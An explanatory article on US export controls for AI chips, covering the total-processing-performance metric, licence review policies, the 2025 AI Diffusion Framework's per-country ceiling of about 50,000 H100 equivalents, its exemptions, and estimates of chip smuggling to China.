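# Per-country chip quotas and conditional export licences in AI governance

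## AI chips, processing performance and export licences

Per-country chip quotas and conditional export licences are two tools a government can use to limit how much computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) other countries acquire. A quota caps the total that exporters may send to one country over a set period. A conditional licence allows a particular sale, or sales to a particular buyer, on stated terms, such as security at the data centre or a promise not to resell. The United States combined the two in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), often called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export rules for chips, issued the framework. The framework limited most countries to 790 million units of computing power through 2027, equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100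 AI chips, and offered countries and companies ways to obtain more. BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, and a rule of November 2026 formally removed most of it.

### Why large models need thousands of chips

An AI model is a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a long series of arithmetic operations. Numbers called weights determine how much each operation counts. An untrained model produces nonsense. To train it, developers run large quantities of data through it while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the output. Most of the arithmetic consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third, and an AI chip can do an enormous number of these steps at once. The most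 common kind of AI chip is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Engineers designed GPUs for drawing images, and AI researchers adopted them between about 2010 and 2012.

In its 2025 framework, BIS classed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations as the most advanced. An H100 chip performs at most about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers (numbers that take up eight binary digits). At that rate, one chip would need about 1,600 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, and 10,000 chips would need about two months. Real training runs take longer because no cluster sustains its theoretical peak and because developers often use 16-bit numbers, which the chip processes at half the speed.

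Developers' use of computing power has grown much faster than chips have improved. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) reports that the computing power behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold in 13 years. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by spending more and linking more chips together. They kept doing so because performance improves in a fairly regular way as a model gets more computing power, data and weights.

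Running a trained model also takes chips. One copy may need only a few dozen, but a popular service needs thousands to answer all its users at once. Google attributed 60% of the energy it used for machine learning between 2019 and 2021 to running models. Officials who justify a chip limit by the dangers of training are therefore also limiting how much AI a country can run in its own data centres.

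### Why governments control chips

Chips are easier to control than data, algorithms and trained models, which anyone with a copy can duplicate at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. While one company is using a chip's computing power, another cannot, and whoever holds the chip can deny others access by unplugging it. Officials can count chips and read their performance off a datasheet. Large clusters are also hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s, which Amazon's cloud business had announced, would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling.

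Few firms can make such chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, produces the large majority of the most advanced ones, and it depends on lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML. A government with leverage over those two firms can influence the supply of these chips to nearly every buyer in the world.

The argument is strong when chips leave the factory and weaker after that. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export controls depend on someone being able to check how a buyer uses a chip after the sale, notice diversion (the movement of a lawfully exported chip to a user or place that the licence did not allow), and stop restricted users from renting equivalent chips over a network. The controls themselves provide no means of doing this. Satellite images can reveal most large data centres but not which models run inside them. Better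 algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a given capability, and Ansari thinks the period in which so few firms make the chips is already ending. Anyone who caps the number of chips therefore starts with a count that is reliable on the day of export and has to work to keep it accurate.

### Total processing performance

Chips differ a great deal in power, so a limit on their number alone would simply push buyers towards the fastest ones. BIS counts total processing performance (TPP) instead. The official definition is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

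TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical maximum number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations. The bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores. If the chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest score counts.

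For the H100, Nvidia's datasheet gives 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero, and BIS does not accept it. Without sparsity the rate is half as high, according to Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a specification page from a university computing service. The datasheet rate already includes the factor of 2, which leaves one multiplication:

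1,979 × 8 = 15,832

At 16 bits, the chip performs half as many operations per second as at 8 bits, on numbers twice as long, so its score is the same. At 64 bits, it performs only 67 trillion operations per second, for a score of 4,288. BIS uses the higher score.

Dividing an amount of TPP by about 15,800 converts it to H100 equivalents, so 790 million TPP is about 50,000 chips. The actual number of chips a quota allows depends on the model. Nvidia also sells a slower PCIe version of the H100, which performs 1,513 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity and so has a TPP of 12,104. Each of these uses about three-quarters as much of a quota as the standard H100. A newer chip with twice the H100's 8-bit rate would have a TPP of about 31,700 and use twice as much. A fixed TPP ceiling therefore allows fewer chips as chips improve, but the same total computing power.

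TPP measures a chip's theoretical performance. It leaves out memory and the speed at which chips exchange data, which both affect how well thousands of chips work together. BIS also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced circuitry in square millimetres, to separate modern designs from older, bulkier ones. A data-centre chip falls under the strictest controls if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. The H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold.

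### How a US export licence works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department keep a list of controlled goods and require licences for them, as GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, explains. An exporter first checks whether the item is on the list. The H100 chip is listed under the number 3A090. Whether exporting it requires a licence depends on the destination country, who will own or use the chip, and how it will be used. The rules also cover resale from one foreign country to another, and can cover a transfer within a single country.

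Some sales qualify for a licence exception, a standing permission for anyone who meets its terms. BIS created one in 2023 for gaming chips and weaker data-centre chips. A firm using this exception to send Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming chip to China had to notify BIS at least 25 days before shipping, but did not have to file a full application.

Everyone else has to apply for a licence, and BIS reviews the application together with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. Officials follow the review policy set in the regulations. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless they find a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Case-by-case review has no default outcome, and under a policy of denial they refuse the licence. Officials can also attach conditions to the licences they grant, and BIS gave this in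 2025 as one reason for requiring licences even where it saw little risk.

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, worked through how the rules of October 2023 would treat a shipment of H100s:

| Buyer | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Any company in China | Presumption of denial |
| Saudi subsidiary of Alibaba (Chinese) | Presumption of denial |
| Saudi subsidiary of OVHcloud (French) | Presumption of approval |
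| German subsidiary of Tencent (Chinese) | Case-by-case review |
| German company, with no party from an arms-embargoed country in the deal | No licence needed |

Two buyers in the same Saudi city could get opposite answers for the same chip because one is headquartered in Hangzhou and the other in France.

Nvidia designs the H100 in the United States, but TSMC makes it in Taiwan, and a chip can be shipped from there to the Gulf without entering the United States. BIS covers that route with the foreign direct product rule, which extends US licensing to foreign-made goods if the maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. TSMC's plants use American equipment, so the rule covers the chips they make. Since 2023 BIS has also required chip factories to investigate the customer before making any design that has more than 50 billion transistors (the H100 has 80 billion) and high-bandwidth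 memory.

### The controls of October 2022 and October 2023

In October 2022 BIS began to require licences for exports to China of advanced AI chips, computers that contain them and machines for making them. It argued that Chinese military and intelligence services would use the chips to design weapons, speed up military decisions and run mass surveillance, and that even small quantities mattered. The controls applied to chips that passed both a threshold for processing performance and a threshold for the speed at which they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia then designed chips for the Chinese market that stayed below the data-exchange threshold. This was legal, but BIS came to believe that these chips could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones.

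BIS rewrote the test in October 2023. It dropped the data-exchange threshold, added performance density and extended the controls to 43 more countries, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, where it worried that chips would be diverted to China. It also considered a buyer's headquarters for the first time, so a company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country now needed a licence to obtain the chips anywhere in the world. BIS wanted to stop Chinese firms from training models in data centres they set up abroad. CSET noted that these firms could still rent chips remotely from cloud companies based elsewhere. Businesses complained about the speed and complexity of the changes and asked for longer notice of new rules. BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and parts.

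### The three country groups of 2025

Earlier controls dealt with small quantities of chips reaching the wrong buyers, but in 2025 BIS turned to large quantities going almost anywhere. It reasoned that any export of the means to build frontier models raises the risk of theft or diversion, even to a trustworthy buyer in an allied country. It therefore required a licence to export advanced chips to any destination, and grouped destinations by how easily a buyer could get a licence or qualify for an exemption.

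Eighteen allies got the easiest terms: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Spain, Italy, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden, Norway, Finland, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS chose places whose governments had measures against diversion and whose companies it expected to use AI in ways that served the common security interests of the United States and its partners. A company based in one of them could generally buy the most advanced chips under a licence exception once it had certified that it would follow rules on resale and remote access. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Macau and for the arms-embargoed countries, which include China, Russia and Iran.

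All other countries made up the middle group, often called Tier 2, which included Poland, Switzerland, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Some of them faced much stricter controls than before. A Polish firm with no link to an arms-embargoed country could import H100s without a licence under the 2023 rules, but under the 2025 framework a large order would need either a licence that counted towards a national limit or a special status for the buyer.

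BIS capped the TPP it would license to each country in the middle group. Applications had a presumption of approval below the cap and faced a policy of denial once licences had used it up. An agreement between governments could raise a country's cap by up to 100%, if the US government accepted the other government's assurances about protecting the chips. A company could also apply to become a validated end user, a buyer that BIS approves in advance. In return for meeting conditions on security and human rights, it received an allowance separate from the country's cap and, by 2027, several times larger.

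## How the 2025 ceiling of 50,000 chips per country worked

The ceiling takes up only a few paragraphs of the US export regulations. They are in paragraph (b)(10)(iii) of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, and they are instructions to licensing officials, not a ban on exports. Officials treat each licence application as follows:

1. If the chips are going to an arms-embargoed country or Macau, or to a company headquartered in one, officials apply a presumption of denial.
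2. If the chips are going to one of the 18 allies, or to a company headquartered in one, officials apply a presumption of approval, with no ceiling.
3. For all other destinations, officials apply a presumption of approval up to 790,000,000 TPP per country for the period from 2025 to 2027.
4. Once a country has reached that figure, officials apply a policy of denial to further applications.
5. If the US government has accepted security assurances from the country's government, officials use a higher figure, up to twice as large.

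Every country in the middle group started with the same ceiling, so India had the same limit as Singapore. BIS set no figure for the years after 2027 and planned to review the ceilings annually with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense.

### How BIS counted

BIS would add up the TPP of the advanced chips, and of computers containing them, that it had licensed to each country since the start of 2025. Earlier exports would not count, so a country whose companies had bought heavily in 2023 and 2024 would still start at zero and keep its older chips.

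An applicant had to attach a purchase order, or an equally firm contract, for the actual number of chips. The contract could depend on BIS granting the licence. Licences generally lasted one year. These terms made it harder for a company to reserve part of a country's ceiling without using it. But BIS did not divide the ceiling among buyers, so in effect it was first come, first served. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that a single cloud company could use up a whole country's ceiling with one cluster of 20,000 Nvidia GB200s, which would cost about $1 billion.

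Companies could follow the count on a public dashboard in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which listed each country's ceiling and the TPP licensed so far. BIS promised to update the dashboard regularly. It started the count in January 2025, although exporters did not have to comply with the rule until 15 May. Patel and colleagues could not see how BIS would learn of shipments made in between. BIS did not have to solve this problem because it never enforced the ceiling.

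BIS also called the ceiling an "installed base", meaning the chips in place in a country, which does not quite match a count of licences. BIS wrote in its explanation of the rule that chips would stop counting if they failed or if their owners lost, damaged, relocated or resold them, but Section 742.6 contains no procedure for subtracting them. Read literally, the explanation also means that smuggling a chip out of a country would make room for another, which BIS is very unlikely to have intended.

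### A total for three years, not a yearly quota

The ceiling is easily mistaken for an annual limit of 50,000 chips. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet released with the rule, gives the limit as 50,000 advanced GPUs per country without specifying a period. In one sentence of its explanation of the rule, BIS described totalling the TPP licensed to each country "in a given calendar year".

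In § 742.6, BIS defines the 790 million TPP as a cumulative figure for the whole period and rules out adding a new allowance each year. A yearly quota would have let a country import about 150,000 H100s by the end of 2027, three times the real limit. According to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, a country that used up its ceiling in 2025 would have had to wait until after 2027 for more. The wait applied only to purchases under ordinary licences, since several other routes stayed open.

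### From TPP to chips

Dividing the ceiling by the TPP of an H100 gives the number of chips:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900

Patel and colleagues calculate a ceiling of 49,901 H100s because they use a slightly less rounded figure for the chip's speed, and CSIS gives the same number. CSIS estimates that this many H100s would cost roughly $1.25 billion. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, an older and weaker chip, so in January 2025 the ceiling still looked fairly generous.

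It looked less generous for newer chips. CSIS converted a round 50,000 H100s into 21,987 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,192 of its GB300s. Those figures imply a TPP of about 36,000 for the B200 and 60,000 for the GB300. Starting from exactly 790 million TPP gives slightly lower numbers:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips that fill the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| H100, PCIe version | 12,104 | about 65,300 |
| H100, standard version | 15,832 | about 49,900 |
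| B200 | 36,000 | about 21,900 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | about 13,200 |

A government that planned a data centre for 50,000 chips in early 2025 could have filled about a quarter of it with a full allocation of GB300s. CSIS also estimated that, if chip performance kept doubling every 1.9 years, the ceiling would cover only about 6,400 of the newest chips by 2027.

A country at its ceiling would have kept its existing total processing performance (TPP) but fallen behind countries that could keep buying chips. Patel and colleagues objected to the ceiling for that reason, and expected it to hurt most in countries where few companies had validated status and could bring in chips of their own.

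The count also depended on advertised speeds. Patel and colleagues report that an H100 doing real work reaches less than three-quarters of its rated speed. They thought limits based on TPP might persuade Nvidia and AMD to publish more realistic speeds. If BIS had accepted the lower figures, each chip would have counted for less against the ceiling without any change to the chip.

### Chips that did not count

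The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) left many chips out of the count. The most useful exemption for ordinary buyers was the small-order exception, set out in BIS's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*. A customer with no headquarters or parent company in an arms-embargoed country or Macau could receive up to 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance) per calendar year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s or 450 GB300s. This limit reset every January, so one customer could collect about 5,100 H100s by the end of 2027.

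The White House expected the overwhelming majority of chip orders to fall below the limit, especially orders from universities, medical institutions and research organisations. The exception loosened the rules in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, where buyers had previously needed a licence for even a small order of data-centre chips.

Validated end users' chips counted towards their own allowances, so a company that gained this status stopped adding to its host country's total.

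Chips below the control threshold did not count towards the ceiling either. *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025) gives the example of Nvidia's H20. Chips in the band just under the threshold, such as Nvidia's L40, were also exempt from the ceiling, although buyers in some countries still needed a licence for them.

Some chips were not counted even though they were fast enough to exceed the threshold. BIS exempted chips that their makers neither designed nor marketed for data centres (§ 740.8, reproduced in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy). The exemption covered high-end gaming cards in every country except Macau and those in the arms-embargoed group. Patel and colleagues note that some people run AI models on these cards because they are good value.

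BIS also exempted chips that private companies were storing or using to develop and produce other controlled equipment, so the ceiling would not disrupt supply chains. Those companies had to record what entered and left each site and could not use the chips to train AI models.

### Why headquarters mattered

As it had since 2023, BIS considered where a buyer and its ultimate parent company were headquartered, as well as where the chips were going. Patel and colleagues give the example of Volvo, a carmaker based in Sweden, one of the 18 allies. BIS would have treated Volvo as Chinese because the Chinese company Geely owns most of it. BIS kept the licence requirement for such companies in force but did not enforce the newer requirements, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*.

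The location of a company's headquarters could also matter when the company had no link to China. For example, a Malaysian company building a data centre in Germany could not use the licence exception for allies. It had to get a licence, obtain validated status or keep its order within the limit for the small-order exception.

§ 742.6 is unclear about whether the ceiling applied to companies headquartered in an allied country when they shipped chips to a middle-group country. BIS gave these companies a presumption of approval with no ceiling, but it also applied the ceiling to any shipment going to a middle-group country. A German company building a data centre in Malaysia would have fallen under both rules. While Malaysia had room under its ceiling, the conflict would have made no difference, because officials would have presumed approval either way. Once Malaysia had reached its ceiling,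 the company could have cited the presumption of approval, while BIS could have cited a policy of denial.

The questions and answers beside the dashboard cover only how chips are counted. Chips under an ordinary licence count against the country that hosts them, so the German company's purchases would have left fewer chips for Malaysian buyers.

### A worked example

Suppose that BIS had enforced the ceiling, that one middle-group country had no agreement with the United States to raise its ceiling, and that buyers there had made the following purchases.

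| Date | Purchase | TPP | Country's running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | A university buys 1,500 H100s under the small-order exception | 23,748,000 | 0 |
| September 2025 | A telecoms company gets a licence for 10,000 H100s | 158,320,000 | 158,320,000 |
| March 2026 | A cloud company gets a licence for 10,000 B200s | 360,000,000 | 518,320,000 |
| October 2026 | A validated end user buys 20,000 GB300s | 1,200,000,000 | 518,320,000 |
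| February 2027 | A ministry gets a licence for 4,000 GB300s | 240,000,000 | 758,320,000 |
| May 2027 | A bank gets a licence for 528 GB300s | 31,680,000 | 790,000,000 |
| August 2027 | A hospital group applies for 600 GB300s | 36,000,000 | 790,000,000 (refused) |

The bank originally wanted 1,000 GB300s, or 60 million TPP. Only 31.68 million TPP remained under the ceiling, and the presumption of approval did not apply above it, so the bank cut its order to fit. The policy of denial then applied to the hospital group.

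The group could still buy about 450 GB300s under the small-order exception or apply to become a validated end user. It could also say in its licence application that it wanted a higher ceiling for the country, and name officials in its government who could discuss an agreement with Washington.

The country reached its "50,000-chip" ceiling with 24,528 licensed chips, because most of them were newer than the H100. Including the university's chips and the validated end user's, it had lawfully imported about two and a half times its TPP ceiling.

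### Many small buyers

The small-order exception appears to make the ceiling easy to avoid, because BIS set no limit on the number of customers in one country. Thirty unrelated customers, each buying the yearly maximum of 26.9 million TPP, could import 807 million TPP in a single year, which is more than the country's ceiling for all three years. Ten customers could import the same amount by buying the maximum in 2025, 2026 and 2027.

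To keep one buyer from claiming several allowances, the rule treated the ultimate parent company as the customer, so all its subsidiaries shared one allowance. Shipments from every seller counted toward that allowance. Before a shipment, the customer had to certify that it had not used up its annual allowance, and the exporter had to send BIS a copy of the certification within 30 days of shipping. Exporters also had to notify BIS before sending a shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s. They entered a separate code for these sales in their export filings, as the notice *New BIS License Type C75* explains.

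The exception did not cover sales through distributors or transfers within a country. Thirty small buyers therefore could not use it to pass their chips to one company, which would have needed a licence to receive them. The one concession on ownership let an owner headquartered in an allied country count chips against the allowance of another company that would operate them, so one owner could supply several operators.

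BIS accepted that genuinely separate buyers might together exceed the ceiling. It considered 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, well below what a developer needs to train the most advanced models. At their theoretical peak, that many H100s would take about 11 months to perform 10²⁶ operations, and in practice considerably longer. This is a reasonable answer if the danger is one company building a very large cluster, but a weaker one if the aim is to limit a country's total computing power, because a potentially unlimited amount would not count towards the ceiling.

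It also does not deal with buyers who lie. Patel and colleagues argue that people who divert chips to China may already be buying them in small quantities and could continue with somewhat more paperwork. They say Huawei has used a complex network of shell companies to obtain chips and chipmaking tools, and they doubt the US government could prevent the same thing under the small-order exception. The certificates would give investigators a record of each buyer's claims, but BIS would still have to discover when two apparently unrelated companies had the same owner.

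## What the country ceiling was meant to achieve

The country ceiling had four purposes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it wanted to keep frontier training out of the middle group of countries without blocking ordinary uses of AI, to limit diversion to China, and to have companies build the largest clusters in low-risk places. The White House added that governments could get more chips by aligning their policies with American ones, which gave Washington something to bargain with. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, described computing power as "a strategic leverage point" for shaping how AI spreads. A ceiling that suits one purpose can be far too high or too low for another.

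### Keeping frontier training out of the middle group

BIS expected the ceiling to let companies in the middle group develop "any AI models short of the frontier". US agencies had concluded that models trained with 10²⁶ operations would make it much easier to threaten national security, for example by helping amateurs produce chemical or biological weapons. BIS expected such models to spread eventually, but wanted this to happen in stages, so that officials could learn what each generation could do and developers could work on safeguards before the largest clusters appeared worldwide.

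Simple arithmetic shows how close 50,000 H100s come to the frontier. At 16 bits, an H100 performs at most about 989.5 trillion operations per second. Suppose a country puts its whole ceiling into one cluster, the cluster sustains 40% of its peak speed, and the training run lasts 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

50,000 × (989.5 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁶

The cluster would pass 10²⁶ operations after about 58 days. Even 8,000 H100s, less than a sixth of the ceiling, would reach that total in a year. The ceiling therefore did not stop a middle-group country from training a model that BIS would have classed among the most advanced. Such a model would have been impressive in January 2025, since The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) put training the top models at around 10²⁶ operations.

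The ceiling stayed fixed, however, while frontier clusters grew. BIS set the allowances for validated end users about 12 months behind the cluster size it thought developers would need for the most advanced models. Each allowance therefore implies BIS's forecast of a frontier cluster a year earlier: about 120,000 H100 equivalents in early 2025 and 320,000 in early 2026. The table applies the same assumptions, 40% of peak speed for 90 days, to several quantities of chips.

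| Chips, in H100 equivalents | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|
| 1,700 (one year's small-order allowance) | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| 50,000 (country ceiling) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 100,000 (doubled ceiling) | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 320,000 (BIS's implied forecast for early 2026) | 9.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 660,000 (roughly what xAI held at the end of 2025) | 2 × 10²⁷ |

The figure for the American developer xAI comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI chips. xAI could not have put all its chips into one training run, because it also needs chips to answer its users. Still, this one company held about 13 times a country's ceiling less than halfway through the three-year period. The gap kept growing in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped two million H100 equivalents of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, in the third quarter alone, which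 is 40 times a country's ceiling.

An enforced ceiling would probably have kept the middle group away from the frontier by 2026, mostly because American clusters had grown so much. It would also have been more restrictive than BIS said, because a country limited to 50,000 H100s could have trained only models well behind the frontier, not "any" model short of it.

BIS dealt separately with two ways around the ceiling. The first was for a company in the middle group to rent a large cluster in an allied country instead of building one. BIS therefore required buyers using the licence exception for allies to certify that they would not rent companies from outside the United States and the 18 allies enough computing power to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The second was to obtain the weights of a finished model. BIS required a licence to export the weights of unpublished models above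 the same threshold, with a presumption of denial for most destinations. It did not restrict published weights, or the weights of unpublished models weaker than the best published one. It also placed no new limits on using American models through an app or programming interface.

In early 2025, 50,000 H100s were plenty for ordinary use in most countries. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to RAND, said in *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, a ChinaTalk podcast episode recorded when the rule came out, that the new nuclear-weapons supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has 44,000 GPUs. Any middle-group country could have built a supercomputer that size.

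It is harder to say how long the ceiling would have stayed generous. Heim observed in the same discussion that models give better answers when they compute for longer, which raises the number of chips needed for everyday use. But newer chips run models more efficiently than their TPP suggests. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. A country at its ceiling could have replaced old chips with new ones and served more users with the same TPP, provided that BIS actually subtracted the retired chips from the country's total.

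### Limiting what could reach China

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken to China, but several researchers have made estimates. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist worked on one for *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS. They ran many simulations of two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy large numbers of chips from server makers and send some of them on to China. The inputs came mainly from press reports. The median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 chips, but the true number could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

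As a check, the CNAS researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The advertised stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, although the researchers considered this data patchy and probably unreliable.

Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many chips had been smuggled into China. It first added up the diversions alleged in indictments and news investigations, about 282,000 H100 equivalents, and adjusted that figure for false allegations, chips that never arrived and, above all, undetected smuggling. Its central assumption was that investigators and journalists had detected a quarter of the total, a rate based partly on research into tax evasion. It also estimated the number of sellers inside China and how many chips each sold. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000. Epoch AI also compared its result with an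 estimate by Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk.

| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Aqib Zakaria | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100 equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, Epoch AI based part of its model of sellers on the CNAS work, and all three rely on many of the same news stories. The range also depends heavily on the detection rate, for which Epoch AI considered values from 10% to 80%. Customs records may provide better evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.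 C4ADS (2026) studied Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data and identified direct acquisition by Chinese universities and research institutions as one likely route.

If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power, so BIS had good reason to worry about smuggling. But a national ceiling is a poor tool for finding smugglers, because 5,000 licensed chips count the same towards it whether the buyer is a hospital or a front company. The two also compete for the same quota, and the front company may well apply first, leaving less for the hospital.

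A ceiling can limit the size of the largest schemes. US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro sold $2.5 billion of servers to a company that was passing them on to China. Epoch AI estimates that this amounts to about 141,000 H100 equivalents, nearly three times a country's ceiling. The chips missing from the data centres of the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed may amount to more than twice the ceiling. If BIS had enforced the ceiling, neither scheme could have run through a single middle-group country under ordinary licences. Most of the other cases on Epoch AI's list involve a few hundred to a few thousand chips, too few for the ceiling to have affected them.

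Smugglers can also use more than one country. The middle group contained around 150 countries, so their ceilings added up to about 7.5 million H100 equivalents, more than 11 times Epoch AI's median estimate of the total smuggled through 2025. The ceiling could limit diversion from a single country, but it did little to limit the worldwide total.

To catch smugglers, officials need to know where particular chips are and check on them more than once. Goodrich described reports of a data centre that passed an Nvidia inspection, after which the owners packed up the equipment and shipped it out. The licence requirement would have helped even without a ceiling, because it would have given BIS a record of who was supposed to have which chips. But someone has to check those records. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, while BIS's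 annual enforcement budget was $55 million. It recommended that BIS require foreign owners, as a condition of their licences, to prove periodically that their chips were not in China. Software can check this by timing how long a signal takes to travel between the chip and computers at known locations.

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which US rules generally allow and the smuggling estimates leave out. A ceiling works better against renting than against smuggling, because chips that were never imported can't be rented out. But large American cloud companies could have avoided the ceiling by obtaining validated status, and Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said on the podcast that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies.

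### Keeping the largest clusters in the United States and allied countries

Cloud companies build where electricity is cheap, permits are easy to get and governments offer money. CSIS warned that such places are not always reliable partners for the United States. Goodrich compared data centres with chip factories, which Asian governments attracted with billions of dollars in incentives. The American share of chip manufacturing fell from nearly 40% in 1990 to less than 20%, and the United States has since spent billions trying to recover it. Goodrich saw the framework as an attempt to prevent the same loss in AI.

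Heim thought officials had looked at where the chips already were and chosen limits that would preserve that distribution. The country ceiling was only part of this effort, since BIS also limited how much of its computing power a validated cloud company could place in the middle group of countries.

The pattern has largely held without the ceiling. According to Epoch AI, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 was in the United States by October 2026, and about 10% was in China. The remaining 18% was in the rest of the world, including all 18 allies. These figures do not prove that the ceiling was unnecessary, because licence requirements that predated the framework continued to restrict exports to the Gulf, and a total going back to 2022 is slow to show a recent shift. But most companies that could afford enormous clusters were American and had strong reasons of their own to build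 at home.

Refusing to export a chip also does not create space for it in an American data centre. Patel said that Western countries were short of data-centre space and that Nvidia would lose some sales altogether. The Biden administration therefore issued an executive order to speed up the construction of data centres and power plants. Without enough electricity in the United States, a ceiling abroad would have reduced the total number of chips in use rather than moved them to safer places.

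### Something to bargain with

Goujon and colleagues argue that BIS gained leverage by restricting chips nearly everywhere and then offering exemptions. Companies that wanted the exemptions had to track their chips and report where they put them. BIS itself said it expected the country ceiling to encourage companies to qualify for validated status. Governments also had an incentive to cooperate, because the White House offered to double the ceilings of countries that aligned their policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States.

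Using the ceiling as bargaining leverage conflicts with the promise to leave ordinary use alone. An offer of 100,000 H100s is worth little to a country that never expects to need 50,000. If the ceiling limits what a country can buy, its government has a reason to negotiate, but its hospitals and businesses may be short of chips until it reaches a deal. The ceiling gave Washington the most leverage over a few wealthy countries with large plans, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and almost none over Uruguay or Ghana.

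Pressure can also lead countries to look for alternatives. Harithas (2025), writing for CSIS, suggested that middle-group countries might work together on a "Third Way", building AI systems good enough to make them less dependent on Washington without trying to match American technology. This would take years, but a government that expects the United States to keep changing the terms might decide to start.

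### One number for very different countries

The ceiling allowed India one H100 for roughly every 29,000 people and Singapore one for every 120, which makes no sense if the purpose was to let countries use AI in hospitals, schools and businesses.

A uniform ceiling makes more sense if the danger is a single very large cluster, because a cluster that can train a frontier model is the same size in India as in Singapore. If BIS had given India as many chips per person as Singapore, India's ceiling would have been about 12 million H100s. BIS also called the limit a "default", which countries could raise by agreement, and it allowed any number of validated end users in one country, so large countries could expect to have more of them. This is a reasonable defence of the ceiling, but a large country's ordinary businesses would still depend on whether a few companies got through an American approval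 process.

Malaysia had a more immediate problem. Patel said it had been adding around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. If 20,000 chips draw 25 megawatts, 50,000 H100s would draw about 62 megawatts before cooling, or 2% of those three gigawatts. Not all of the new capacity was for AI, but the ceiling would still have covered only a small part of Malaysia's plans.

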